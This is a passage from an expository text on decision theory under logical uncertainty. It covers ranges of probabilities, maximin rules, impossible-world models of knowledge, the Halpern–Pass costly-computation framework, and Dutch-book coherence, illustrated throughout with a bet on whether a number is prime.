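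Halpern and Pucella suggest deciding by the maximum of such a range, the minimum, or some other function of it, depending on the problem. In the $1,000 bet, an agent that goes by the lowest probability of "prime" answers "not prime", while one that goes by the highest, or by the midpoint of 0.57, answers "prime".

Maximin expected utility is a well-known cautious rule. The agent calculates each action's expected payoff using the probability in the range that is worst for that action, then picks the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff. After one "Yes", "prime" could have an expected payoff as low as −$738, and "not prime" as low as −$1,000. Declining always earns $1, so the agent declines. It switches to "prime" at the fourth "Yes", when even the lowest posterior exceeds 0.5005. In the $2 bet, it switches at the fourteenth.

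Halpern and Pucella show that one cannot avoid ranges by splitting a hypothesis into cases and adding up their weights. In their example, Bob's coin is fair and Alice's is either double-headed or lands heads three times in four. Someone tosses one of the two coins and gets heads. The weight for "Alice's coin" is 2/3 if hers is double-headed and 3/5 if it is not, but splitting and adding gives 7/9, which is more than either. With a prior of 0.01, that sum would give a posterior of about 0.034, when the correct value is between 0.015 and 0.020. An agent with a threshold of 0.03 would then act when it should not.

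Maximin has its own problem, because running the test can make the agent abandon a good bet. Before the first run, the agent knows that "not prime" has an expected payoff of $860. If the test then returns "Yes", the agent declines and gets $1. But if it had used maximin to choose a complete plan before running the test, it would have planned to answer "not prime" whatever the result. That plan earns $860 on average at every possible error rate, whereas planning to decline after a "Yes" guarantees an average of only about $466.

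Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, discuss this conflict, known as time inconsistency. The choice that is best according to a rule made before an observation can differ from the best choice after it. This cannot happen to an agent with a single probability distribution. They connect time inconsistency with dilation, where an observation widens the range of probabilities. Here, a "Yes" widens the agent's probability from a single prior of 0.07 to a range from 0.13 to 1.

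The two calculations conflict because they use different worst cases. After a "Yes", the worst case for "not prime" is that composites never pass, so the number is certainly prime. That case does little harm to the plan, because the agent still wins on the 93% of numbers that are not prime. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014), Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the right decision for a maximin agent depends on the game it is playing, and that the best rule is sometimes to ignore the information. For a player who draws random numbers and can commit to a plan, keeping to the plan seems better because its guarantee is almost twice as high.

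### When a partial action is best

An agent can often do something between answering and declining, such as betting a smaller amount. If the smaller bet just scales down the larger one, it does not help an agent that maximises expected dollars. Betting half the stake, for example, has an expected payoff halfway between those of answering and declining, so one of those two is always at least as good.

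A partial action can be better than both acting fully and declining if it keeps a larger share of the possible gain than of the possible loss, each measured against declining. Suppose the $2 bet also allowed the answer "probably prime", which wins $1.50 if the number is prime and loses $100 if it is not. Compared with declining, this keeps half the gain but only about a tenth of the loss. It is the best choice when the probability that the number is prime is between about 0.9951 and 0.9994. With the same prior and error rate as before, the player should decline through the eleventh "Yes", say "probably prime" from the twelfth to the fourteenth, and say "prime" from the fifteenth.

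Scaled-down bets do help a risk-averse agent. Suppose the player has $2,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. After four "Yes" answers, "prime" has a probability of about 0.55. This player would do better to decline than to bet $1,000 on it at even odds. If it could choose its stake, it should bet about $185, which is worth as much to it as a certain gain of $8.62.

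Betting part of the stake can also help a maximin agent with no prior. In the ten-run plan for the $2 bet, answering "prime" after ten "Yes" answers guarantees an average of $1.02 whatever the number is, and declining at that point guarantees $1. Betting half the stake guarantees $1.50, because it does fairly well on both primes and composites. Investors face a similar problem when they are unsure how reliable their information is. Halpern and Pucella cite work by Epstein and Schneider on how this uncertainty affects hedging, which means taking positions that limit the loss if a judgement proves wrong.

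Reversible steps work in the same way, because the agent can undo some of the harm of a mistake. Halpern and Pucella's intrusion-detection software might quarantine a suspicious user instead of banning them. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a ban gains 100 if the user is an intruder and loses 900 if not, while a quarantine gains 80 or loses 50 in the same cases. The quarantine is then the best choice when the probability of an intruder is between about 0.38 and 0.98. After an alarm from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable detector, a prior probability of one in 1,600 is enough to justify a quarantine, but a ban requires about one in 25. These figures assume that someone will review the case and release an innocent user, since without a review a quarantine does as much harm as a ban.

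## How can an agent give probability to states that mathematics rules out?

The prior of 0.07 in the prime-number bet treats the number as a random draw, but the player sees the number before answering. Under the standard theory, the player's probability that it is prime then becomes 0 or 1, and a primality test cannot change it. A player whose probability stays between 0 and 1 must give some probability to a state that contradicts arithmetic.

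### The states Alice needs

Halpern and Pucella show how an agent can give probability to mathematically impossible states, using the example of Alice, who runs Rabin's randomised primality test on a number n. In their first model, Alice does not know n. Her states are the numbers she might have, and all of them are consistent with arithmetic. Once they let her know n, only one state is left. The weight of evidence for "prime" is then 1 if n is prime and 0 if it is composite, whatever the test returns.

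Their second model describes the number as it looks to Alice. A witness is a pick that makes the test return "No". A prime has no witnesses, but for a composite number at least half of the picks are witnesses. Alice knows this much, but she does not know whether n is prime or how many witnesses it has. Halpern and Pucella therefore give her:

- one state in which n is prime and the test always returns "Yes"
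- one state for each whole number k above n/2 and up to n, in which n is composite with k witnesses and the test returns "Yes" with probability 1 − k/n

For 91, this gives 47 states. Only one is mathematically possible, the state in which 91 is composite and has 72 witnesses. In another 45, 91 is composite but has the wrong number of witnesses, so these states represent Alice's doubt about how often her test fails. The remaining state represents the possibility that 91 is prime.

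After a "Yes", comparing the prime state with a composite state gives "prime" a weight of 1/(2 − k/n). This is just above 2/3 when k is just above n/2, and 1 when k equals n. Alice can therefore be sure of a weight of at least 2/3, even though she knows which number she is testing. If she learns that composite numbers pass less than a quarter of the time, she can drop every composite state with k below 3n/4, and the lowest weight rises to 4/5.

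To turn the weight into a probability, Alice has to divide her prior among the states. Suppose she gives 0.07 to the prime state and spreads the other 0.93 evenly over the composite states. Composites then pass about 25% of the time on average, and a "Yes" raises the probability of "prime" to 0.23. If she had put all 0.93 on states with k close to n/2, a "Yes" would have raised it only to 0.13. Her posterior depends on how she spreads her probability over the impossible states, and the bound of 1/2 does not determine that spread.

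### Worlds that only look possible

People seem able to believe the impossible, since someone who glances at 91 and takes it for a prime believes something that could not be true. According to a slogan that goes back to David Hume, nobody can believe the impossible, or even conceive of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) recounts that Hegel took the opposite view.

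Hintikka, who gave logical omniscience its name, also brought impossible states into the theory of knowledge. Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, called them "impossible possible worlds", a world being the philosophers' term for a state. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out the problem Hintikka was trying to solve as a clash between four assumptions:

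1. An agent knows a claim exactly when the claim is true in every world the agent considers possible.
2. Some agents know a claim without knowing everything that follows from it.
3. A claim is logically true exactly when it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that an agent considers possible is logically possible.

Assumptions 1, 3 and 4 together imply logical omniscience, which assumption 2 denies.

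Jago points out that mathematicians learned something from the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which counts against rejecting the second assumption on the grounds that deduction never yields new information. Hintikka rejects the fourth assumption because people cannot follow every consequence of what they know, so they may have to consider options that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction.

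His first account of such worlds used the urn models of the logician Veikko Rantala. Checking a sentence such as "everyone knows someone" is like drawing one person from an urn for each "everyone" or "someone" in it. Ordinary logic keeps the same people available at every draw, but in an urn model some of them may be missing at later draws. This makes the world impossible, though only a sentence with enough draws can reveal it.

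In an example adapted from Jago, Ann knows herself and Ben, Ben knows only himself, and Ann is missing from the urn at the third draw. "Someone knows everyone" takes two draws and is true, as it should be, because of Ann. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" takes three draws and should be false, because Ben knows only himself and he does not know Ann. But nobody can draw Ann third to show this, so the sentence comes out true. An agent who can follow only two draws will not notice anything wrong.

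Jago objects that agents in this model still know every truth of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", because those truths involve no draws. The number of draws is also a poor measure of difficulty. A number is composite if there are two numbers above 1 that multiply to give it, and that definition involves the same number of draws for 91 as for a thousand-digit number. Urn models therefore seem ill-suited to the prime-number bet, where the difficulty depends mostly on the number's length.

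In 1982, Rantala proposed a much looser kind of impossible world, in which the modeller assigns a truth value to each claim individually. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) uses this approach to model agents who are not logically omniscient. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella define such a world by a list of claims, which need not be consistent. A claim is true in the world if it is on the list and false otherwise. An agent that considers possible even one world whose list omits "91 is composite" does not know that 91 is composite.

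This approach can represent any body of knowledge, since a single impossible world can list exactly the claims that the agent knows, but it doesn't predict what an agent will know. In Alice's case, Halpern and Pucella add the restrictions themselves when they set up her states. In each state, n is either prime or composite but not both, and the test has a definite chance of returning "Yes".

Another way to avoid logical omniscience is to require that an agent be aware of a claim before it can know it. The agent can then know one claim without knowing a logically equivalent claim that it is unaware of. But Halpern and Pucella show that the two claims must still have the same probability, because every world given probability in this approach obeys logic. If impossible worlds are given probability too, the two claims can have different probabilities, but it is then an open question whether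 the agent's beliefs are coherent.

Alice knows what "prime" means, and her doubt is about whether 91 fits the definition. Treating a world where 91 is prime as one where people use the word differently therefore doesn't capture her doubt. The philosopher Max Cresswell gave an account of this kind, in which logical words such as "not" mean something else in some worlds. He accepted that this does not show how a contradiction could be true, any more than calling birds "pigs" would show how pigs could fly. Jago objects, as in Alice's case, that the uncertainty is not about meaning, since students can easily tell an ordinary use of a logical word from an unusual one but still fail to recognise many logical truths.

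### The parts of the Halpern–Pass model

Alice's states show what she can learn from a test, but not whether the test is worth running. Halpern and Pass address this by including impossible states in a complete decision problem with eight parts. The agent chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program, rather than choosing an action directly. The machine's output is then the agent's action.

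| Part | What it is | In the prime-number example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The ways things might be | Which numbers are prime, and how each machine behaves |
| Types, T | The agent's initial information, which is also the machine's input | A number below 2⁴⁰ |
| Actions, A | What the agent can do | Answer "prime", answer "not prime", or pass |
| Probability, Pr | How likely the agent thinks each pair of state and type is | For instance, 2/3 for the states where a machine finishes in time |
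| Machines, M | The machines the agent can choose from | A set of primality tests |
| Complexity function, C | The cost of running a machine on a type in a state | 0 within 2²⁰ steps, 10 otherwise |
| Output function, O | What the agent thinks a machine returns on a type in a state | "Prime", "not prime" or "pass" |
| Utility, u | How good the result is, given the state, type, output and complexity | 10 for a right answer or 1 for passing, minus the complexity |

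The expected utility of a machine m is

EU(m) = Σₛ,ₜ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(m, s, t), C(m, s, t))

where the sum covers every pair of a state s and a type t. This is the usual sum for expected utility, except that the agent is choosing a machine and may be unsure how the machine behaves.

The word "type" comes from game theory, where it means a player's private information. In the earlier model of Halpern and Pass (2008), *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, players choose machines, and computation can lower their utility. A machine's output and complexity in that model depend only on the machine and what it reads, including any random digits. In the version for a single decision-maker, both also depend on the state, so the agent can be unsure or mistaken about them.

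Complexity can mean running time, the memory a machine uses, the size of its program, or how hard the program is to find. States can also include ordinary facts. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent wants to open a safe, and each state specifies the number inside, the combination, and how the available machines behave. Representing the agent's doubt about the machines may require impossible states, but its doubt about the combination doesn't, since any of the combinations it considers could be the real one.

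Halpern and colleagues add a function, Prime(s, t), which is 1 if t is prime in state s and 0 otherwise. An answer counts as right in a state if it matches this function, so the answer "prime" earns 10 in a state where 91 is prime. Expected utility is therefore the agent's own estimate of what a machine will earn, which can be far from what it actually earns. An agent that is certain 91 is prime will expect 10 from answering "prime", even though that answer is sure to be wrong.

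### Three ways for a state to contradict mathematics

The output and running time of a deterministic machine on a given input are mathematical facts, just like the primality of the input. For example, a program that applies the rule of thumb of checking only for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 returns "prime" on 91 after a few steps. This follows from the program itself, so a state in which the program does anything else is impossible.

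| | What mathematics implies | The impossible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Primality of 91 | Composite | Prime |
| Output on 91 | "Prime" | "Not prime" |
| Running time on 91 | Within 2²⁰ steps | Longer |

These alternatives combine into eight states, only one of which is possible. In that state, the program gives a wrong answer on time. The program gives a right answer in four of the other states, either because 91 is prime or because the program returns "not prime". Any probability the agent gives to the program being right about 91 therefore comes entirely from impossible states.

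Impossible outputs matter most before the agent runs the program, when it does not yet know the result. Afterwards, it can drop the states with a different output, provided it has read the output correctly. It is still unsure whether the number is prime, which is why its answer may be wrong. Impossible running times matter when there is a deadline, since the agent may not know whether a program will finish in time. Halpern and colleagues even allow a state in which a machine halts when it actually runs forever.

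### Why not pick the machine that prints the right answer?

Penalizing computation does not count against a machine that just prints the right answer, because it does almost no computation. Halpern and Pass see two ways to keep this machine from automatically being the best choice.

One solution is to make the agent choose a machine before it learns the number. A machine that always prints "prime" will then be wrong whenever the number is composite. Halpern and Pass do not specify the utility of a wrong answer, so suppose it is −10, before any deduction for lateness. If primes and composites are equally likely, always printing "prime" has an expected utility of 0, less than the 1 from passing. A machine that tests its input can do much better.

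But choosing early still allows some ready-made answers. Numbers below 2⁴⁰ have at most 40 binary digits. A machine with more than a trillion internal settings could have a separate path for every such number, read the digits one by one, and give the stored answer after about 40 steps, so it would always be correct and on time. To exclude this machine, the model must penalize machines that are large or hard to find, or leave it out of the set of available machines.

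Choosing early also does not remove the need for impossible states. To calculate a machine's expected utility without them, the agent would need to know what the machine returns on each number and how long it takes, and real agents rarely know this.

The other way is to let the agent choose after seeing the number, but with beliefs that leave open whether it is prime. The machine that prints "prime" is then worth 10 in some states and −10 in others, so it is no longer automatically the best choice.

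Printing a fixed answer can still be a good choice. If the agent will receive a random number below 2⁴⁰, odd or even, the correct answer is "not prime" about 96% of the time. Always printing "not prime" is then worth about 9.3 if a wrong answer is worth −10. Halpern and Pass suggest improving on this with a simple test that runs for 2²⁰ steps and returns "not prime" unless it finds that the number is prime.

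Halpern and Pass say that the right time to choose a machine depends on the application. A programmer who writes a primality test for other people has to choose before knowing which numbers they will enter. In the prime-number bet, the player already has the number, so letting the player choose a machine with open beliefs seems more natural.

### A machine that may be wrong or late

Suppose the agent has a number below 2⁴⁰ that it considers equally likely to be prime or composite. It can run a machine that it thinks has a 2/3 chance of being right and, independently, a 2/3 chance of meeting the deadline. A right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and a late answer is worth 10 less in either case.

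| Answer | Timing | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | On time | 4/9 | 10 | 4.44 |
| Right | Late | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | On time | 2/9 | −10 | −2.22 |
| Wrong | Late | 1/9 | −20 | −2.22 |

The last column adds up to 0, so the agent should pass and take 1. If both chances were 0.9, running the machine would be worth 0.81 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 − 0.09 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 7, so the agent should run it.

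In general, if p is the chance of a right answer and q the chance of meeting the deadline, running the machine is worth 20p + 10q − 20. A gain in accuracy therefore adds twice as much value as an equal gain in punctuality. If the two chances are equal, running the machine is at least as good as passing when both are at least 0.7.

If a wrong answer were worth 0 instead of −10, running the machine with both chances at 2/3 would be worth 3.33, and the agent should run it. The agent would be indifferent if a wrong answer were worth −7.

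The agent may also have a better machine. Halpern and colleagues mention that an agent can pass if a quick algorithm has not produced an answer after a fairly short time. Suppose the agent adds a timer that stops the machine just before the deadline and passes. If the test has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time and a 2/3 chance of being right when it does, the new machine is worth 4/9 × 10 − 2/9 × 10 + 1/3 × 1, or about 2.56. The agent should now run it, even though the test is no more accurate or punctual than before.

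Whether accuracy and punctuality are independent matters only with the timer, because without it lateness subtracts 10 from the payoff whether the answer is right or wrong. If the wrong answers would all have come late, the timer removes them all and the machine is worth 7. If they all come on time, the machine is worth only 0.33, and the agent should pass without running it. So the agent needs a probability for each combination of accuracy and punctuality, which a probability over whole states provides.

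### Where the probabilities come from

The model takes the agent's probabilities as given. One natural source for them is a machine's record on similar inputs. For example, a rule of thumb might classify a number above 5 as prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Of the numbers from 6 to 100, this rule classifies 25 as prime, and 22 of them are. An agent that knows this record but not which numbers the rule gets wrong might give "91 is prime" a probability of 22/25, or 0.88.

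In the $1,000 bet, this agent would answer "prime" on 91 and lose $1,000. But if it did the same for all 25 numbers, it would win $1,000 on 22 and lose $1,000 on three, for a net gain of $19,000. Passing every time would earn $25. So 0.88 seems a reasonable guide for an agent that cannot tell the three composites from the primes, even though it gives most of the probability for 91 to an impossible state.

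Further computation lets the agent drop some of those states. If it also tries dividing by 7, it finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and drops the state in which 91 is prime. The same check shows that 49 and 77 are not prime. Any composite number up to 100 has a prime factor no greater than 10, so a number that passes all four checks must be prime. An agent that knows this can then be certain whether each of the 25 numbers is prime.

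Choosing similar inputs is partly a matter of judgement. The rule's record up to 100 is little evidence of how it will do near 2⁴⁰, where most numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are composite. An agent that used 0.88 for those numbers would be badly overconfident.

Halpern and Pass assume that an agent can assign a probability to an event such as a machine halting within 10,000 steps, but they acknowledge that working out such probabilities also takes computation. They suggest extending their model so that machines compute probabilities and utilities as well as actions. An agent could then start with a range of probabilities and narrow it by computing. It would need a rule for acting on a range, such as maximin expected utility, and they note that it is then less clear what counts as an optimal decision. Alternatively, they suggest, the agent could have all the relevant probabilities for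 the machines it can choose from, but would have to do computation to add new machines to the set.

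## Can beliefs about impossible states be coherent?

An agent that gives "91 is prime" a probability of 0.88 may do well over many similar bets, but its belief is open to three objections. Anyone who knows that 91 is composite can sell the agent a bet that is certain to lose. If a modeller can add any impossible state, the model seems to fit every set of beliefs and so rule nothing out. It is unclear what utility means in a state that cannot occur, such as one where the agent wins money by calling 91 prime.

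### A bet that loses for certain

The statistician Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as betting prices. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, present his argument as a game in which an agent announces a price p for a ticket on each claim. A ticket pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. An opponent then decides how many tickets to sell to the agent, or buy from it, at those prices. If the agent ends up with a tickets on a claim, it gains

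a × (X − p)

where X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a is negative if the agent has sold tickets. The prices are incoherent if the opponent can choose trades that cost the agent money in every state. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they follow the rules of probability.

For example, an agent might price both "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" at $0.60. The opponent sells it one ticket on each for $1.20 in total and pays out $1, whatever the weather.

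With a mathematical claim, a single bet can be enough to guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent's price for "91 is prime" is 0.88 and tickets pay $1,000 if the claim is true. The opponent sells the agent a ticket for $880. The ticket pays nothing in every state that respects arithmetic, so the agent is certain to lose $880. If the agent has the same price for "97 is prime", the opponent buys a ticket from it for $880 and collects $1,000, so the agent is certain to lose $120. The agent can avoid a certain loss only by setting its price at 0 for 91 and 1 for 97.

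Seidenfeld and colleagues make the same point about the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2. An agent that considers all ten digits equally likely calculates an expected value of 4.5, so it would pay $4.50 for a ticket that pays the digit in dollars, even though that ticket is certain to pay $2.

An agent can partly protect itself by quoting a lower price for buying than for selling and declining to bet at prices in between. If it buys at 0.80 and sells at 0.95, it can still lose $800 by buying the bet on 91 or $50 by selling the bet on 97. It is completely safe only if it buys at 0 and sells at 1, which in practice means never betting.

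### Which states count

Whether a bet loses in every state depends on which states one includes. In the agent's impossible state, where 91 is prime, the $880 ticket pays $1,000 and the agent gains $120, so from the agent's perspective the bet might win. De Finetti's theorem also applies to this larger set of states, provided that "prime" and "composite" exclude each other in each state, as they normally do. If the agent's prices come from a probability distribution over these states, no opponent can find trades that lose the agent money in all of them.

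In his 1967 reply to Savage, Hacking defends such an agent by weakening the rules of coherence. The standard rules require an agent to be certain of every logical truth. They also require that if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Hacking applies these rules only where the agent knows the relevant logical facts. The agent may therefore give "91 is prime" a probability of 0.88 before it tries dividing by 7, but not after it has found that 91 is 7 × 13.

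Hacking's rules still exclude some beliefs. The player of the prime-number bet knows that a number cannot be both prime and composite. If it prices "91 is prime" at 0.88 and "91 is composite" at 0.30, an opponent can sell it a $1,000 ticket on each claim for a total of $1,180 and pay out only $1,000. The player could have noticed this $180 loss by adding the two prices, but it would have had to factorise 91 to avoid the $880 loss.

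Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent if the agent decides which states count. This seems a fair challenge, because Hacking's rules require less of an agent that notices less. An agent that has never noticed that "prime" and "composite" exclude each other could hold both of these prices without breaking the rules.

### What the opponent needs to know

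An opponent that sells both tickets doesn't need to know anything about 91, but one that sells only the ticket on "prime" must know that 91 is composite, because it would lose $120 on the same trade with 97.

To see how much this knowledge is worth, consider the 25 numbers that passed the earlier check for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, of which 22 are prime. Suppose the agent gives each number a 0.88 probability of being prime, and so will buy or sell for $880 a ticket that pays $1,000 if the number is prime. An opponent that sells it tickets on all 25 collects $22,000 and pays out $22,000. An opponent that also divides by 7, which the agent has not done, can sell it tickets on 49, 77 and 91 and buy tickets on the other 22. This opponent makes $2,640 on the three composites and another $2,640 on the primes.

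Similarly, someone who has already seen the result of a horse race can win money by betting against a person with sensible opinions about the horses, but this doesn't make those opinions irrational. The comparison is imperfect because the agent could have worked out that 91 is composite from what it already knew, while nobody could have deduced the winner of the race. But this difference has no practical importance for an agent that lacks the time or skill to do the calculation.

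The offer of a bet can also be evidence. If the agent knows that its opponent has factorised the numbers and sells tickets on "prime" only for composites, being offered a ticket shows that the number is composite, and the agent should refuse. De Finetti's game does not allow the agent to refuse, because it must announce its prices first and then accept any trade.

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven mathematical claims. It also discusses arbitrage, or risk-free profit from badly set prices, among traders with limited computational resources. Such a trader can make a risk-free profit from a badly priced claim only if they can work out in time whether the claim is true.

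### Probabilities relative to limited resources

The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that probabilities should depend on the deductions an agent has the resources to make. He restricts the steps of inference that the agent must respect, so logically equivalent claims can have different probabilities. For example, an agent that can divide only by 2, 3 and 5 must be certain that 87 is composite, since 87 is 3 × 29, but it can remain unsure about 91. If it can also divide by 7, it must be certain about both. Daniel Garber had taken a similar approach in 1983, requiring agents to respect only the logic of words such as "and", "or" and "not".

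Seidenfeld and colleagues object that real people's reasoning need not have the limits that such rules set. Someone might remember from school that 91 is 7 × 13 and still overlook that 87 is divisible by 3. They also object that none of these proposals, including Hacking's, provides a decision theory. That gap seems easier to fill, since an agent with a probability for each of its own states can maximise expected utility over them, as in the Halpern–Pass model.

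Another strategy is to hide the question from the person who answers it. I. J. Good imagined a statistician whose assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", passes on only part of what he knows. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply this to the sixth decimal digit of π. A random point in a circle falls inside the largest square that fits in the circle with probability 2/π. The assistant draws 10¹⁶ random points and tells the statistician how many fell in a certain region, but not that the region is this square.

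The statistician starts with no view about the region's share of the circle. After hearing the count, she is more than 99.9% sure that the share is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant knows that the share is 2/π, so he can convert her answer into a probability of at least 99.9% that the digit is 2.

The statistician's probabilities are coherent because she does not know that she is estimating a mathematical constant. Halpern and Pucella's first model of Alice avoids impossible states in the same way, because Alice does not know her number. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask how the statistician could state exactly what she knows about π in order to design a suitable replacement question. The player of the prime-number bet has a similar difficulty, because it must decide which facts about its number to ignore.

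### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to measure how incoherent an agent is. Rounding probabilities to either two or ten decimal places can make them incoherent, but rounding to ten seems less serious. Their measure divides the loss that an opponent can guarantee the agent will suffer by the amount at stake. In one version, the rate of incoherence for a single mathematical claim is |X − p|, where p is the agent's price and X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A price of 0.88 for "prime" has a rate of 0.88 for 91, which is not prime, and 0.12 for 97, which is.

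They also show that an incoherent agent still has reason to use the usual formulas of probability. Suppose it gives three horses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 of winning, which add up to only 0.9. It must now price a bet on C that is called off if B wins. The formula for conditional probability gives 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.29. At that price, the new bet does not increase the agent's rate of incoherence.

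An agent may start with incoherent probabilities for a quantity but know how likely each observation is for each possible value. If it keeps applying Bayes' rule to independent observations, its probabilities almost certainly converge on the true value and its rate of incoherence falls to 0. Repeating Rabin's primality test has the same effect. If the number in the bet is prime and the player begins with a probability of 0.07 that it is, the player's rate of incoherence is 0.93. If the player updates using the bound of 1/2 on the test's error rate, the rate of incoherence falls to 0.45 after four "Yes" answers and 0.013 after ten.

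For a composite number, the rate can rise before it falls to 0. It starts at 0.07, a mistaken "Yes" raises it to 0.13, and a "No" then brings it to 0. The player also cannot calculate its own rate, since that would require knowing whether the number is prime. The measure is therefore more useful for justifying treating a computation as evidence than for helping the player decide about a particular number.

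### Do impossible states rule anything out?

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare impossible states with three other ways to model agents that are not logically omniscient.

| Approach | When the agent knows a claim |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | The claim is on a list of what the agent knows |
| Awareness | The agent is aware of the claim, and it is true in every state the agent considers possible |
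| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's algorithm returns "Yes" |
| Impossible states | The claim is true in every state the agent considers possible, including impossible ones |

Earlier work had shown that all four approaches can represent any finite collection of known claims, even a contradictory one. Halpern and Pucella point out that the awareness approach does this only by letting the agent consider no states possible. Every claim is then trivially true in all the states the agent considers possible, so the agent knows whatever it is aware of. If the agent must consider at least one ordinary state possible, it cannot know both a claim and its negation.

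This difference matters for probability because an agent needs at least one state to assign probability to. In awareness structures, all the usual rules of probability still apply because every state is ordinary. Lists and algorithms determine what an agent knows without referring to states, so assigning probabilities to states doesn't affect that knowledge. With impossible states, the only rule that still holds is that the probability of a claim lies between 0 and 1.

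The probabilities of the states still add up to 1. But if a state with probability 0.18 makes both "91 is prime" and its negation true, the claim can have a probability of 0.88 and its negation 0.30. So the objection that impossible states rule out almost nothing is correct when the modeller may choose those states freely.

Cozic (2005) gives a weather example in *Impossible states at work*. An agent assigns probability 1/8 to each of four ordinary states, which cover the combinations of sunny or not and windy or not. It assigns probability 1/2 to a fifth state, where "sunny" is true but "sunny or windy" is false. The agent's probability is therefore 3/4 for "sunny" but 3/8 for "sunny or windy". An opponent could charge the agent $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is sunny, and pay the agent $0.375 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is sunny or windy. The opponent would make at least $0.375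 in any weather.

If the agent learns that "sunny" implies "sunny or windy", it drops the fifth state. Bayes' rule then gives the two statements probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4, and the opponent's profit disappears. Cozic also shows that partly restricting the impossible states preserves some of the usual rules of probability. For instance, if "or" works normally in every state, the probability of "p or q" cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of p and q.

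Halpern and Pucella suggest generating the states from a description of the situation and removing those that fail a simple test. If an agent is unsure whether 49, 77 and 91 are prime, there are eight possible combinations of answers and so eight states, seven of them impossible. Each state makes a number either prime or not prime, never both, so the probability that it is prime and the probability that it is not must add up to 1. If the agent finds that 91 is divisible by 7, it removes the four states where 91 is prime. The modeller still has to choose the description and the test, but this choice restricts what the agent can believe.

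### Deriving impossible states from choices

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, infers from an agent's choices which impossible states the agent considers possible. For example, an agent that takes $100 over a box evidently considers it possible that the box is empty, even if the value of a remote digit of √2 implies that the box contains $200.

Lipman sees three problems with adding every impossible state in advance. First, the standard theory requires an agent to rank all conceivable bets on its states, so adding states gives a limited reasoner more comparisons to make. If the reasoner can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2, Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, though only one is mathematically possible. Second, it is hard to justify including a state where 200 × 1 is not 200. Third, the theory relies on the agent's preferences after learning any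 event, even a contradictory one. Lipman doubts that anyone has sensible preferences after learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

His method avoids these problems by using only preferences about ordinary bets after consistent information.

1. Start with the mathematically possible states and the bets whose payoffs depend on them.
2. For each consistent set of information, record how the agent ranks the bets after thinking about that information.
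3. If two logically equivalent sets of information lead to different rankings, add a state in which one set is true and the other is not.
4. Find probabilities, utilities and payoffs in the added states for which the agent's rankings maximise expected utility.

Suppose an agent would answer "prime" in the $1,000 bet if told that the number is 91, but would decline if told it is 7 × 13. The two descriptions are equivalent, so the standard theory cannot represent this agent. Lipman's method adds a state where the number is 91 but not 7 × 13. If that state has probability 0.88 after the agent hears "91", and "prime" wins $1,000 there, answering "prime" is worth 0.88 × $1,000 − 0.12 × $1,000, or $760. After the agent hears "7 × 13", only the ordinary state is left, and answering "prime" is worth −$1,000.

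Lipman proves that such a representation exists under fairly weak conditions. A utility function must be able to represent each ranking. One set of information counts as at least as informative as another if the two are equivalent and the agent responds to them in the same way, or if adding the second to the first changes nothing. This relation must be transitive, and one set must be at least as informative as another exactly when it is at least as informative as each item in the other. The proof adds one of two further conditions, the simpler being that the agent's language contains at least one contradiction.

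Lipman acknowledges that transitivity excludes an agent with a fixed amount of time to think. Suppose an agent has time for only one step of reasoning. If it is told that a number is 91, it can work out that the number is divisible by 7. If it is also told that the number is divisible by 7, it can work out that the number is composite. But if it is told only that the number is 91, it runs out of time before concluding that the number is composite. This is a serious restriction for the prime-number bet, where the player often lacks time. The condition on separate items similarly excludes an agent that can reach two conclusions but learns something further when told both together.

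The derived states are not unique, and Lipman places no restrictions on payoffs in impossible states. In the example above, the impossible state could instead have probability 0.5, with a payoff of $2,520 for answering "prime". Answering would still be worth 0.5 × 2,520 − 0.5 × 1,000, or $760. The agent's choices therefore cannot show whether it thinks 91 is probably prime or expects an unusually large prize if it is.

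The theorem also describes choices without justifying them. Lipman compares impossible states to utility functions, which represent people's choices even though people don't consciously calculate them. His result shows that an agent with impossible states can have orderly preferences, but not that those preferences are rational or that an opponent who knows more arithmetic couldn't exploit them.

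### Utility in a state that cannot occur

The prize in the prime-number bet is ordinary money, so the agent can value $1,000 the same way in the impossible state where 91 is prime as in the actual state where it is composite. Mathematics only rules out winning the money by calling 91 prime.

Cozic builds a model of choice on this distinction. Each state describes the world and what every available action would yield. A state is impossible if it assigns an action a result that differs from the correct formula's. Utilities apply to the results in the usual way.

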